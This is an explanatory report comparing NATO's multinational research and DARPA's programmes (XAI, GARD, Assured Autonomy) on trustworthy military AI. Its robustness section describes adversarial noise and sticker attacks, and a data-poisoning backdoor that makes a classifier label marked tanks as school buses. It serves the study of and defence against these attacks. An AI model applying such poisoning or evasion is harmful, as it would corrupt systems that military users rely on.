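# NATO's multinational research on trustworthy military AI compared with DARPA's programmes on explainability, robustness and assurance

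## Who does the research and what it tries to establish

Armed forces now use machine-learning software to find vehicles in aerial pictures, sort intelligence and steer uncrewed aircraft. Such software can do well on average and still fail in ways its makers did not foresee, so researchers on trustworthy military AI try to give its users grounds for relying on it. NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) brings together experts whom nations lend to a common study, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), an agency of the United States Department of Defense, pays competing teams to build new methods and then tests them.

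The two differ in their work on robustness, meaning whether a system keeps performing when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. On the NATO side, measures of robustness were surveyed by task group IST-169, a team of national experts with at most three years to study one problem and report on it. De Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* that the group was formed because many projects studied how to manipulate learning systems and too few studied how to build sturdier ones. They were particularly worried about armed forces that buy a commercial system and cannot check how the seller trained it.

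DARPA had taken up a similar weakness two years earlier. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), it planned to fund several teams to build defences against deceptive inputs, and another to build the testbed on which a government evaluator would attack those defences. The attacks had to come from the published literature, because DARPA did not want the teams to invent new ones. The call also set numerical targets, which rose with each of three phases, for how much lost accuracy a defence had to recover.

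It is hard to tell from the results what each way of organising research produces that the other does not. NATO and DARPA differ in funding, purpose and choice of problems as well as in organisation, so a difference in output does not by itself show that one arrangement works better. They also overlap, since the United States belongs to NATO and American scientists can join the STO's groups.

### The two institutions

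The NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO) exists to meet the shared scientific needs of the alliance and its partner nations. Its *2021 Collaborative Programme of Work* (2021) describes three executive bodies under a Science and Technology Board. The Office of the Chief Scientist, at NATO headquarters, advises NATO's leaders. The Collaboration Support Office (CSO), near Paris, gives administrative support to the task groups and other joint activities. A maritime research centre at La Spezia in Italy runs its own experiments.

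Most of the NATO AI research relevant to this comparison belongs to the collaborative programme of work, the full list of activities that nations agree to carry out together. At the start of 2021 the programme had 298 activities, and 47 small teams were checking whether new ones would be worth starting. In 2020 the STO estimated that the network behind the programme had about 6,000 scientists, engineers and analysts from national laboratories, universities and industry. Six panels and one modelling group divide the subjects among them. "IST" in a group's number stands for the Information Systems Technology panel.

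DARPA began in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised the United States with the Sputnik satellite. Its mission is still to prevent and create strategic surprise, according to Matt Turek, deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Most research ideas come from programme managers, who design programmes and select teams. They serve for a limited time, which Turek described as a deliberate way to force turnover.

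In DARPA's explainability programme, XAI, for example, eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The Naval Research Laboratory, a government body outside the twelve teams, served as evaluator.

| | NATO Science and Technology Organization | DARPA |
|---|---|---|
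| Whom it serves | NATO, its member nations and its partners | The United States Department of Defense |
| Who decides what to study | Nations, through their representatives on the panels and the Board | DARPA, largely on the ideas of its programme managers |
| Who pays for the research | The nations or organisations that lend the experts; customers pay for the maritime centre's work | DARPA, through contracts, grants and similar awards |
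| Who does the work | Teams of national experts; the maritime centre's own staff | Outside research teams that win a competition |
| What usually comes out | Technical reports, meeting proceedings, some joint demonstrations | Software, data, test results and scientific papers |

### One picture and three properties

Suppose a drone photographs the vehicles on a road, and an onboard program labels each one "tank", "truck" or "school bus". The program is a machine-learning classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels using a rule derived from examples rather than written by a programmer. Those examples are its training data, in this case many thousands of correctly labelled vehicle pictures. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its labels match the given ones as often as possible.

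This procedure does not ensure that the classifier recognises tanks by their turrets and tracks. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in mud, the classifier may learn to detect mud instead, because that works nearly as well. It will still score well on similar pictures, so the mistake will not show up in its score.

**Explainability** concerns whether a user can tell why a system acted as it did and when to rely on it. According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can give its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) turned this into questions a user might ask, such as "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?"

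An analyst who sees only the word "tank" and a confidence score of 93 per cent cannot answer any of these questions. If the program also highlights the part of the picture that most influenced its decision, and that part is mud, the analyst has reason to doubt this label and every later one from muddy ground. Nobody can tell by inspecting the software whether analysts make better decisions with such help, so Gunning and Aha called for experiments with people to measure their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance at the task and whether they trusted the system when they should.

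Making a system explainable may also make it less accurate. Gunning and Aha saw an apparent tension between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain. Their graph of the trade-off is notional, though, and plots no measurements.

De Marchi and colleagues approached the opacity of these systems differently, as a problem of accountability. They wanted a record, made at the time of a decision, that someone could later use to verify that the decision was correct on the information then available. The analyst at the screen may have no use for a complete technical log, and an explanation that does help the analyst may be useless to an investigator a year later.

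**Robustness**, described earlier as steady performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, is a vague term until two things are specified. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European technical standards, calls them "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For the drone, the measure that has to hold steady might be the share of all vehicles that the classifier labels correctly, or the share of tanks that it misses. A change that barely affects one figure can make the other much worse. The classifier also has to withstand at least three quite different threats.

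Distribution shift, where a classifier's inputs differ from its training data, can occur without any enemy action. For example, a drone's classifier may be trained on pictures of vehicles in summer daylight and then used over snow at dusk. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists lighting, perspective and image quality as common causes of distribution shift in computer vision.

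An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Turek described how an attacker can either add a pattern of noise to the image data or design a sticker to put on a tank so that the software mistakes the tank for a school bus.

To test for noise attacks, researchers have to fix how much an attacker may change. Write *x* for the original picture as a list of pixel values, *y* for its correct label and *f* for the classifier. A common rule allows the attacker any altered picture *x′* in which no pixel value has moved by more than a perturbation limit, ε:

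|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

The attack succeeds if *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, which a person would hardly notice.

If the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 unaltered test pictures correctly, its ordinary accuracy is 95 per cent. If an attack within this limit then makes it mislabel 600 of those 950, its robust accuracy, the share of the 1,000 that it still labels correctly under the attack, is 35 per cent. That figure applies only to the attack and limit tested. A stronger attack within the same limit might lower it, so a high robust accuracy can result from a weak attack rather than a strong defence.

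The sticker does not fit this rule, because it changes only a small patch of the picture and changes it by far more than 8 steps. A classifier that withstands every change within the limit may still fail against the sticker. In the GARD call, DARPA raised the same objection to the most promising defence at the time, which protected a model only against the kinds of change its designers had chosen to measure.

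A system that withstands ordinary disturbances will not necessarily withstand deliberate ones. DARPA left general noise out of GARD because an attacker can consistently produce alterations that would almost never occur by chance.

The remaining threat is tampering during training, before the drone flies. De Marchi and colleagues asked whether someone could train a missile detector to ignore one type of missile, inside a model so large that the buyer could not find the manipulation. For the vehicle classifier, a saboteur might slip pictures of tanks with a small yellow mark, labelled "school bus", into the training data. The finished program could then pass every normal test and still classify any tank with the mark as a school bus. Researchers call this data poisoning, and GARD covered it too.

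**Assurance** is about what evidence justifies using a system. The officer who has to approve the drone needs an argument that the whole aircraft is acceptably safe for a stated task, and a good score on test pictures is only one part of it. Engineers call the argument and its evidence an assurance case. It might include trials over several kinds of terrain, results under attack and a runtime monitor, which checks the system during operation and passes a picture to a human if, for example, it differs too much from the training data.

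Explainability and robustness both contribute to this argument. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists both among the main challenges in certifying systems that contain learned parts. But they are not sufficient, because the officer could have a classifier whose outputs are well explained and which withstands every known attack, and still lack evidence about what the aircraft does when the camera freezes.

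Learning systems also disrupt the older way of gathering evidence, in which engineers follow a strict design process and then use tests to show that the product complies. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that this approach assumes a system stops learning once it is in service. The agency's answer was what it called continual assurance. SRI, a research institute that took part, describes this in *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* as a provisional judgement of safety and correctness made at design time, then updated through monitoring and re-evaluation as the system and its surroundings change.

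DARPA gave XAI and Assured Autonomy each a definition to work from, but the STO has no approved vocabulary for AI. Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, a survey of STO research from 2010 to 2021, that the organisation's groups use terms inconsistently. Two NATO reports on "robustness" may therefore be about slightly different things.

### The main activities

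- **2016:** DARPA publishes the call for XAI.
- **May 2017:** XAI begins, on a plan of four years.
- **August 2017:** DARPA announces Assured Autonomy, with driverless vehicles and uncrewed aircraft as its examples, in a notice from DARPA (2017).
- **2018:** NATO's task group IST-163 starts work on deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, in cyber defence.
- **February 2019:** DARPA issues the GARD call, for a programme of 48 months.
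- **2021:** XAI ends, by the dates in Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. De Marchi and colleagues publish the paper from IST-169. In December GARD's testbed and other tools become public, as reported by Cooper (2021), in *DARPA Initiative Open Sources Tools Repository for AI Adversarial Defenses Evaluation*.
- **2022:** IST-163 finishes. Assured Autonomy still appears in May among the projects on a Pentagon website, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022).
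- **Fiscal year 2024:** GARD winds down. Some of its tools have by then gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

DARPA had a separate programme for each of explainability, robustness and assurance. The aims of the two NATO groups correspond less closely to these properties. According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*, IST-163 aimed to pool the allies' knowledge of deep learning in cyber defence, find the gaps between civilian products and military needs, and examine how nations could share data and models. It is therefore a poor match for XAI or Assured Autonomy.

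IST-169 and GARD are much more alike, but they had different starting points. The NATO group began with military buyers and military sensors, while DARPA treated GARD as basic research and excluded military datasets.

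## The case for research agreed among nations, and how a NATO task group works

A DARPA programme manager can start research by paying teams to do it. The STO has to persuade governments to lend it experts, because governments employ many of them and decide how they spend their time. Its rules for reaching agreement are short, and they account for much of what task groups can and cannot do.

### From an idea to a report

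Suppose an engineer in a Norwegian defence laboratory has drone software that labels vehicles well in summer but badly over snow. She suspects that laboratories in Canada and Estonia have the same problem, and she wants a common way to measure it. Under the rules in the NATO Science and Technology Organization's 2021 programme, working scientists like her can propose research, as can panel members and NATO bodies, but at least four nations must support a proposal before work begins.

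A proposal for a study would most obviously go to the IST panel, which usually meets twice a year. If the panel is unsure whether the study is feasible, it can set up an exploratory team to find out. Each NATO nation on the panel then states whether it would join the team and commit resources to it. An idea that already has strong support can skip this stage.

The next step is a technical activity proposal, which the panel must approve unanimously. The proposal then goes to the Science and Technology Board under a silence procedure, which means the activity is officially approved if no Board member objects within two weeks. A task group's three years start at its first meeting. During that time the group may organise a joint technology demonstration, and at the end it publishes its findings as a technical report or memorandum.

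The STO's panel on systems concepts and integration seems to have taken one AI topic along this route. NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* (2024), the collaborative programme of work for that year, lists an exploratory team on the barriers to trust in complex autonomous systems. By the autumn the panel had a proposal for a full task group on establishing trust in autonomous and AI systems, planned to start in January 2025. The proposal appears in *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO* (2024), a list of new STO activities open to experts from the Czech Republic. The link between the team and the task group is a guess from their titles, but according to the Czech list, the year's exploratory teams can be expected to return as larger activities.

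Task groups can run past the three-year limit. IST-163, the group on deep learning in cyber defence, ran from 2018 to 2022. Four other task groups with AI or machine learning in their titles appear as continuing activities in both the 2021 and the 2024 programmes. The pandemic caused some of these delays. Pavel Zůna, then director of the STO's support office (the CSO), wrote in the 2021 programme that about a third of its activities were running late.

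The rules barely changed between the two programmes. In 2024 an activity still needed four supporting nations, unanimous committee approval and two weeks without an objection from the Board, and it still had three years to finish. The later programme adds that a committee alone can approve an exploratory team, and that a task group may run field trials.

### What the nations have to agree on

The four supporting nations are offering to do some of the work, while the others have agreed only to let the study go ahead. A nation with no interest in snow can vote for the Norwegian engineer's study without sending anyone, but any nation that dislikes the study can stop it, first in the panel and again at the Board.

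The proposal, which sets out what the group will study and what it promises to deliver, needs unanimous approval. The published rules describe no second vote on the findings. But experts from several countries who write one report have to find wording that all of them can accept, so a blunt sentence about one country's equipment may be softened or cut.

Agreeing to joint research does not bind a nation's own laboratories. Norway could join the study and still test its classifiers differently at home, withhold its images, or ignore the report. In its *Science & Technology Strategy*, NATO (2025) accepts that the competence and capacity of the whole research enterprise depend on the nations' sovereign decisions about policy and funding.

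Every nation has the same power to block, but some chair far more activities than others. According to totals calculated from the STO's 2020 figures, which cover NATO members and a few close partners, Americans made up about 19 per cent of participants and held 30 per cent of the chair posts. The United States, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands together held almost four-fifths of those posts. The number of participants alone does not explain the difference, because Turkey sent 432 people, nearly as many as Germany, but chaired only 8 activities to Germany's 61.

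### Where the AI work sits

No single STO panel is responsible for AI. In its 2021 programme, the STO tagged 54 activities, including exploratory teams, as related to AI, and they were spread over all six panels and the modelling group. But it applied the tag loosely, including to a task group on personalised medicine in mental health and another on how coalition forces keep each other supplied.

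A stricter count includes only activities whose titles name AI, machine learning or a particular form of it, such as large language models. The 2021 programme had 19 such activities and the 2024 programme had 25. The Czech list of autumn 2024 has 6 among its 119 entries.

| Panel or group | Tagged as AI, 2021 | AI in title, 2021 | AI in title, 2024 | AI in title, autumn 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
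| Information Systems Technology | 13 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| System Analysis and Studies | 11 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Human Factors and Medicine | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Sensors and Electronics Technology | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Modelling and Simulation Group | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied Vehicle Technology | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Systems Concepts and Integration | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **54** | **19** | **25** | **6** |

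These are counts of titles, so a three-day meeting counts the same as a three-year study, and the totals do not measure how much research the nations did. They do show that AI appears in the work of people who build sensors, study soldiers and plan operations, as one would expect when each panel chooses its own subjects.

The titles also became more specific about trust. In 2021 IST-169 was the only AI activity with "robustness" in its name. The IST panel's activities due to start in 2024 included a task group on AI assurance and security, another on defending machine-learning systems against adversarial attack, and an exploratory team on explainable AI in decision support. By then DARPA's XAI had ended and GARD was winding down. The timing could be criticised as late, but it meant the NATO groups could start from DARPA's published results.

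### The argument for working this way

The best reason for allies to do research by agreement is that they expect to fight together. If Norway passes its drone's labelled pictures to a Canadian headquarters and says the classifier is 95 per cent accurate, the Canadians cannot use that figure unless they know which pictures the classifier was tested on, in what weather they were taken, and whether a missed tank counted for more than a mislabelled truck. If both countries measured accuracy in the same way, the Canadians could compare the Norwegian system with their own and decide how far to rely on it.

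Even an excellent laboratory cannot supply a common measure on its own, because the measure is useful only if other countries adopt it. In a task group, the people who write the measure come from the countries that would have to use it. NATO's 2025 strategy lists interoperability between nations among the benefits of its research, and the NATO STO describes the collaborative programme as its main contribution to interoperable forces.

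So far this benefit has been only partly realised. Granak, Reding and colleagues found that the STO's own groups used AI terms inconsistently. Each group has to reach agreement among its own members, but the rules don't require it to agree with other groups.

Allies can also learn from each other without handing over their data. IST-163 is a good example, because armed forces have strong reasons to be secretive about cyber defence. A deep-learning program for detecting intruders may learn from records of network traffic. Those records could reveal how a country's military networks are laid out and where attackers have got in, so its government will be reluctant to share them. Its experts can still tell their allies which methods worked, which products did badly on military networks, and how many labelled examples a program needed before it became useful.

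IST-163's brief was roughly this kind of exchange. The group was to pool knowledge, look for gaps and study the question of data sharing. The IST panel also planned a workshop under the group's title for the summer of 2021. Such workshops usually have at most 30 invited experts, and this one was not open to the public.

None of those aims required IST-163 to build a better detector or to compare existing ones on the same data. A country could still gain a good deal from the group's work, for instance by learning that two allies had already tried an approach and given it up. But somebody with a budget has to close any gap the group finds, and the rules do not specify who.

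The third argument is that sharing research saves money. Norway has already paid for the engineer's winter trial. If she brings its results to a task group, and experts from three other countries bring theirs, each country learns from four trials after paying for one. John-Mikal Størdal made this case as director of the CSO in the 2024 programme: nations make in-kind contributions, supplying their own staff time, data, travel or equipment, and in return multiply the value of what they already spend. Sharing works best when the trials are similar enough to compare without repeating each other, and it doesn't help with experiments that no country wanted to pay for.

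Small members probably gain the most. In 2020, 27 Estonians took part in 28 STO activities, and 10 Latvians took part in 10. Either country would probably struggle to run its own research programmes on so many subjects. According to *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO*, joining is free, although NATO seldom covers participants' costs, and doctoral students with a related thesis are welcome. For 2021, the STO also planned a lecture series on AI for decision-makers in military intelligence and surveillance, with stops in Germany, Italy and Sweden.

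Countries that send nobody can still read the published results, and the STO expected to publish more than 100 technical reports and meeting proceedings in 2021. It is less clear how much of this the public can read. Of the 119 entries on the Czech list, only 14 are labelled for public release, and another 16 require a security clearance. The remaining 89, including all six AI entries, are "NATO Unclassified", which the STO treats as separate from public release. These labels apply to the proposals, and the final reports might carry different ones. If they do not, a defence ministry in a small member state may be able to read work on trustworthy AI that universities in the same country cannot.

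### Safe topics, scarce time and reports that bind nobody

When any nation can block a proposal, those drafting it have a reason to choose a subject that no nation will oppose. A survey of published methods is easier to agree on than a trial in which one ally's equipment might do badly in front of the others. IST-163's mandate to pool knowledge could be an example, since it threatens no nation.

In defence of the unanimity rule, only four countries have to want a study, so a specialised topic can go ahead as long as the others tolerate it. Not all of the titles are timid, either. The 2021 programme had a task group on an artificial legal adviser for "hyperwar", and the 2024 programme had one on using camouflage and deception to counter AI systems. But these examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the programmes list only the proposals that succeeded. Without a record of the proposals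 that nations blocked or researchers never dared to submit, nobody can work out what research the rule has prevented.

Time is also a problem. Zůna wrote that volunteers from the nations lead the panels part-time, typically on top of their normal jobs. Members of a task group may find it easier to make time than panel leaders do, because the study can overlap with work their employers already pay for. But if the Norwegian engineer's own project runs into trouble, her laboratory will want her back, and the task group has no contract to keep her.

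The CSO handles some of the administration for these people. Remote meetings also helped, and Zůna noted that they let more experts contribute during the pandemic. But they were no use for field trials, and travel restrictions badly disrupted the classified groups.

The most important objection for this comparison is that nobody has to act on a task group's report. NATO concedes something similar in its own strategy, acknowledging that to bring new technology into use quickly it would need resources and coordination at a level that "does not exist in NATO at this time". That statement is about the alliance as a whole, but the task groups' reports have to pass through the same system.

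The STO's results can spread in several ways. Experts may use what they have learned when they return home. The panels keep in touch with military users, and the Office of the Chief Scientist promotes the results inside NATO. Some groups demonstrate technology as well as writing about it, and the STO planned 13 such demonstrations for 2021. All of these routes depend on someone taking an interest, and none lets a group require anyone to use its results.

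A stronger obligation might not help, since studies are easy to start partly because nations are free to ignore the reports. If a vote for the snow study committed every nation to adopt its test, governments would examine the proposal much harder, and some would probably object to a study that they now approve readily.

### New strategies, mostly old rules

NATO has adopted two strategies to get more use out of this research. The first covers only the collaborative programme and runs from 2024 to 2030. The Science and Technology Board had approved it, along with a set of actions to carry it out, by the time of the 2024 programme. The strategy's four objectives are to turn ideas into military advantage efficiently, to make the programme a strategic asset for the nations, to attract talented scientists, and to see that results have an effect and reach their users in time. The last objective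 addresses the complaint about unused reports, at least as an aim. But the 2024 programme, which announces the strategy, also restates the old rules on support, unanimity and silence, so the strategy did not replace them.

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the second, the science and technology strategy for the whole alliance, on 5 June 2025. It supersedes the 2018 strategy (NATO, 2025). The older strategy already encouraged technical demonstrations to narrow the gap between research and the delivery of equipment.

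The new one has three goals. The first, "Anticipate and Invest", is for NATO and the nations to look ahead, recruit experts and fund the right fields, including AI. The second, "Safeguard and Protect", is mainly about shielding researchers and their work from interference by rivals, but also covers promoting NATO's principles of responsible use. The third, "Orchestrate and Energise", is to coordinate more closely and use results faster. Here NATO wants researchers to work directly with soldiers, and wants more validation by experiment.

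Only this third goal could change anything for a task group. NATO set up its bodies for buying equipment, planning defence, running digital services and backing new companies independently of one another. The strategy treats them as parts of one enterprise, with the STO as the focal point for coordinating research. A group like IST-163 might then know better whom to tell about the gaps it finds. The strategy also calls for more investment but sets no amount and leaves the decision to the nations.

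Reform of the STO continued after the ministers had acted. Steen Søndergaard began a three-year term as Chief Scientist on 1 July 2025. His two main objectives as chair of the Board were to strengthen the impact of research results and to make sure that the STO's internal adaptation delivered what NATO expected (NATO, 2025).

He returned to the subject that November in NATO Defense College's *NATO's Chief Scientist* (2025), an interview about his first hundred days. He wanted the STO to be "fit for purpose" and to learn from regular feedback. He also spoke of eight scientific and technical committees, where the 2024 programme had seven. He mentioned no change to how nations approve a study, and the ministers' strategy contains none.

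## The case for funded competition, and how a DARPA programme works

A DARPA programme manager needs an idea and the backing of the agency's leaders, who decide whether to fund it, but does not have to find four willing governments. Managers traditionally make their case by answering questions that George Heilmeier drew up when he ran the agency in the 1970s, such as what the project is trying to do, how people do it today and what is new about the approach. If the leaders agree, DARPA publishes a call and outside teams bid for the work.

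### From an idea to a public call

Research in the XAI programme began about two years after DARPA formulated it in 2015, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In August 2016 David Gunning, the programme's manager, presented his plan at a proposers' day, a briefing for potential bidders.

DARPA held the proposers' day for GARD on 6 February 2019 and issued the call six days later, with Hava Siegelmann as programme manager. Bidders had two weeks to submit a short abstract and about eight weeks to write a full proposal. DARPA told them to budget for a start on 1 December, less than ten months after the call.

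A call divides the programme into technical areas, each with its own teams and tasks. GARD's two areas were defences and the testbed. An organisation could bid in both, but DARPA would select it for only one, so no team could build the test for its own defence. For XAI, Gunning expected eight to twelve teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year, to build explainable systems, and one more team to work on the psychology of explanation.

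The call also shapes the research by excluding some kinds of work. GARD would not fund small improvements to current practice or a defence against one particular attack.

### What bidders had to promise

Suppose a university group has a new way to protect the drone's vehicle classifier from altered pictures and wants GARD money to develop it. The group could first send DARPA an abstract of at most five pages. DARPA would reply that it was interested or explain why it wasn't. The group could submit a full proposal even if DARPA discouraged it.

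In that proposal, of up to 25 pages plus appendices and costs, the group had to explain what was new in its algorithm, why it should work, and how it would cope with physical attacks such as stickers. Every team had to cover sound, video or both, as well as still pictures. The group had to split its work into tasks, each with a measurable milestone, and list how many hours each leading researcher would give to GARD and to other projects. DARPA planned to write conditions about these researchers into the awards, whereas a NATO task group has no comparable control over its members.

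Once selected, the teams owed DARPA their source code, quarterly technical reports, monthly financial reports and a monthly call with the programme manager.

XAI's bidders had more freedom, because they proposed their own test problems for the first phase. They could choose data analysis, in which a system picks out items of interest for an analyst, or autonomy, in which it learns to carry out missions in a simulator. In either case, they had to say what the system would learn, what explanations it would give, and which decisions those explanations would help a user make. Gunning asked them to avoid problems tailored to a single project.

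DARPA judged GARD proposals first on scientific and technical merit, then on their contribution to the agency's mission, and last on whether the costs were realistic. It did not score them against each other, since the bidders were not all offering to do the same work, and it could fund all of them, some or none. DARPA's managers may ask outside experts for advice but do not have to follow it (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*). However, only a contracting officer could decide whether a GARD team received a contract, a grant or some other kind of award.

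### Tests, targets and money

GARD ran in three phases, the first lasting 12 months and the other two 18 months each. The teams began with a single sensor, moved on to several of the same kind, and finished with mixed sensors and adaptive defences. They met the evaluators twice a year, and the main tests took place near the end of each phase.

DARPA measured a defence by how much of the lost accuracy it won back. Let *N* be the classifier's accuracy when nobody attacks it, *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence, and *M* its accuracy under the same attack with the new defence. The main score was

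(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

A score of 1 means the defence recovered all the accuracy lost to the attack. If an attack cuts the accuracy of the drone's classifier from 95 per cent to 35 per cent, and the new defence raises it to 65 per cent, the score is 30/60, or 0.5.

A second score compared the new defence with an existing one. The score is (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*), where *B* is the existing defence's accuracy under the attack. If an existing defence brought the drone's accuracy back to 50 per cent, it would have recovered 15 points and the new one 30, so the new one would score 2.

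| Target to exceed | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| What that would mean for the drone's accuracy | 53% | 77% | 92% |
| Gain relative to an existing defence, still images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gain relative to an existing defence, sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

The hundredfold improvement in the last row is an odd target. A defence can hardly recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so it can beat an existing defence a hundredfold only if the existing one recovers less than 1 per cent. A team's chance of reaching the target therefore depended heavily on how bad the existing defence was. DARPA also wanted results "in the 90th percentile" across random samples of inputs, which might mean that nine samples in ten had to reach the target or only that the best one in ten did.

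XAI's slides set no numerical threshold. In the first phase, each team would demonstrate its system on its own problem. In the second, the evaluator would test the systems twice on common problems. The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning methods as a baseline. Gunning offered what he called extra credit for systems that helped users find and correct errors.

These tests matter partly because DARPA could act on the results. It reserved the right to fund GARD teams in instalments, with options for further work at the end of a phase. If a team did badly in Phase 1, DARPA could decline to fund its Phase 2 work. But a team that missed a target could still keep its funding, because DARPA said it would weigh the result against other factors, including how much computing the defence needed.

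This power is better documented at ARPA-E, an agency the US government set up within the Department of Energy on DARPA's model. Its staff can abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget or timetable, according to *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), an earlier paper by Goldstein and Kearney. According to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, managers there can quickly end a stalled project at their own discretion.

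A programme then ends on a date known from the start. GARD's teams had to make their final delivery in month 48, including a testbed that other organisations could take over. XAI's teams had to deliver software toolkits and a final report. DARPA's research plan ended with these deliveries, and the later development of the tools depended on whoever took them on.

### The argument for paying rivals

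The case for DARPA's method starts with problems that the market neglects. A company that sells vehicle classifiers has little reason to spend years defending them if its customers cannot tell a well-defended product from a weak one. Researchers were not close to solving the problem on their own either. In the GARD call, DARPA described a field growing pessimistic because attacks kept defeating each new defence. Supporters of the method would say that such a problem needs several full-time teams and someone to pay them.

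Advocates of funded competition also want one person to be responsible for the money. IFP's *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022) reports that Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, credits much of the model's success to empowering programme managers. The person who designs the research also controls the funds, so a manager who sees a better approach can fund it without first persuading a committee.

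This is more plausible for changing course than for getting started. DARPA planned to begin research in both XAI and GARD about nine months after each programme's proposers' day, and it had been preparing XAI since the year before. The STO seems to have gone from an exploratory team on trust in autonomous systems to a planned task group about as quickly. Once work is under way, though, DARPA can move money from one team to another, which a task group cannot do because it has no funds to distribute.

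A DARPA programme can change managers, because they serve limited terms. XAI took about six years from formulation to finish. Gunning presented it in 2016 and 2017, but DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, names Matt Turek as project lead. Someone was in charge throughout, but the person who chose the teams may not be the one who has to explain the results.

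Funding rival teams is supposed to help because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. Another set of slides by Gunning shows that by November 2017 XAI had teams trying very different approaches. One experimented on a trained model to work out what caused its decisions, another justified a decision by showing the user similar examples from the training data, and a third built models from probabilistic logic instead of deep learning. If DARPA had backed only the most promising of these and it had failed, nobody would have known whether the others could have done better. Testing them all on the same task would also show which ideas to drop, something researchers seldom publish about their own work.

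XAI only partly met this ideal. In the first phase the teams worked on different problems, so results on a strategy game could not be compared with results on cooking videos. Even in the second phase, teams that had chosen data analysis had no reason to attempt the autonomy tasks. Competing teams also shared researchers. Oregon State University led one team and had a researcher in UCLA's, and Eric Ragan of Texas A&M worked for two. This probably helped good ideas spread, but it made the eleven teams less independent than they appear. GARD came closer to the ideal, because every team building defences had to protect still images.

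Supporters of the fixed end date believe that people work harder on a problem when they cannot count on more time. Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, used this reasoning in 2021 when he proposed ARPA-H, a health agency modelled on DARPA. According to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*, the agency's director would serve a limited term to maintain urgency, and the agency could start or stop funding at a moment's notice. The reasoning seems plausible, but a deadline also discourages teams from trying anything that might take six years to work.

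### What research on the model has found

People usually defend DARPA by naming its successes, the best known of which is ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. A list of successes doesn't show how often DARPA's programmes fail, because few people remember the ones that came to nothing. An agency that failed in nine out of ten programmes could have as impressive a list as one that failed in half. The list also doesn't show whether somebody else would have made the same inventions a little later, or more cheaply.

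Surprisingly little measurement is available to replace the list. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, define the model by its administrative flexibility and its managers' authority to design programmes, choose projects and manage them actively. They think it suits mission-driven research on young technologies, in fields where existing institutions are poor at developing new ideas. Defences against adversarial examples fitted that description well in 2019. However, the paper argues where the model should work without testing whether it does.

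Goldstein and Kearney note that most research on DARPA itself is qualitative. Their 2024 study examined ARPA-E instead, because it had kept the records they needed. At ARPA-E, outside experts score every full proposal, and a programme director then recommends which ones to fund. Using proposals from 2009 to 2015, the researchers compared the projects that directors chose with those that would have won on scores alone. They also interviewed several directors.

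About half of the funded projects had scores too low to have won funding on scores alone. Directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic, and proposals that reviewers had called "creative". On short-term measures, the low-scoring projects did as well on average as the others.

That is good evidence that directors use their discretion, and that using it did not visibly lower the quality of the work. It is weaker evidence that their judgement is good. They may have spotted the best of the low-scoring proposals, or the scores may have predicted so little that almost any choice would have done equally well. Goldstein and Kearney could not use the proposals that directors turned down to settle this, because ARPA-E never funded them. The earlier research they review, on medical grants, is divided on how well reviewers' scores predict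 results.

The working paper has also not been peer reviewed, and Kearney discloses that he works for an investment firm that backs some companies that have received ARPA-E funding. Energy research differs from military AI, and "short-term" results leave out the breakthroughs that are supposed to justify the model. In Physics Today, Goldstein rejected the assumption that high-risk projects must do worse than safer ones. People disagree about what to count even though ARPA-E has good records. The agency objected to a *Nature Energy* study of its start-ups, saying it left out companies that had grown out of university research.

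The finding about divided reviewers is the most useful for a comparison with NATO. A proposal with one passionate supporter and several doubters has a fair chance with an ARPA-E director, but a single vote against it can stop it in an STO panel. The study compares ways of choosing projects, so it does not support the separate claim that testing rival teams on one task produces better research.

### Yardsticks, understanding and one country's priorities

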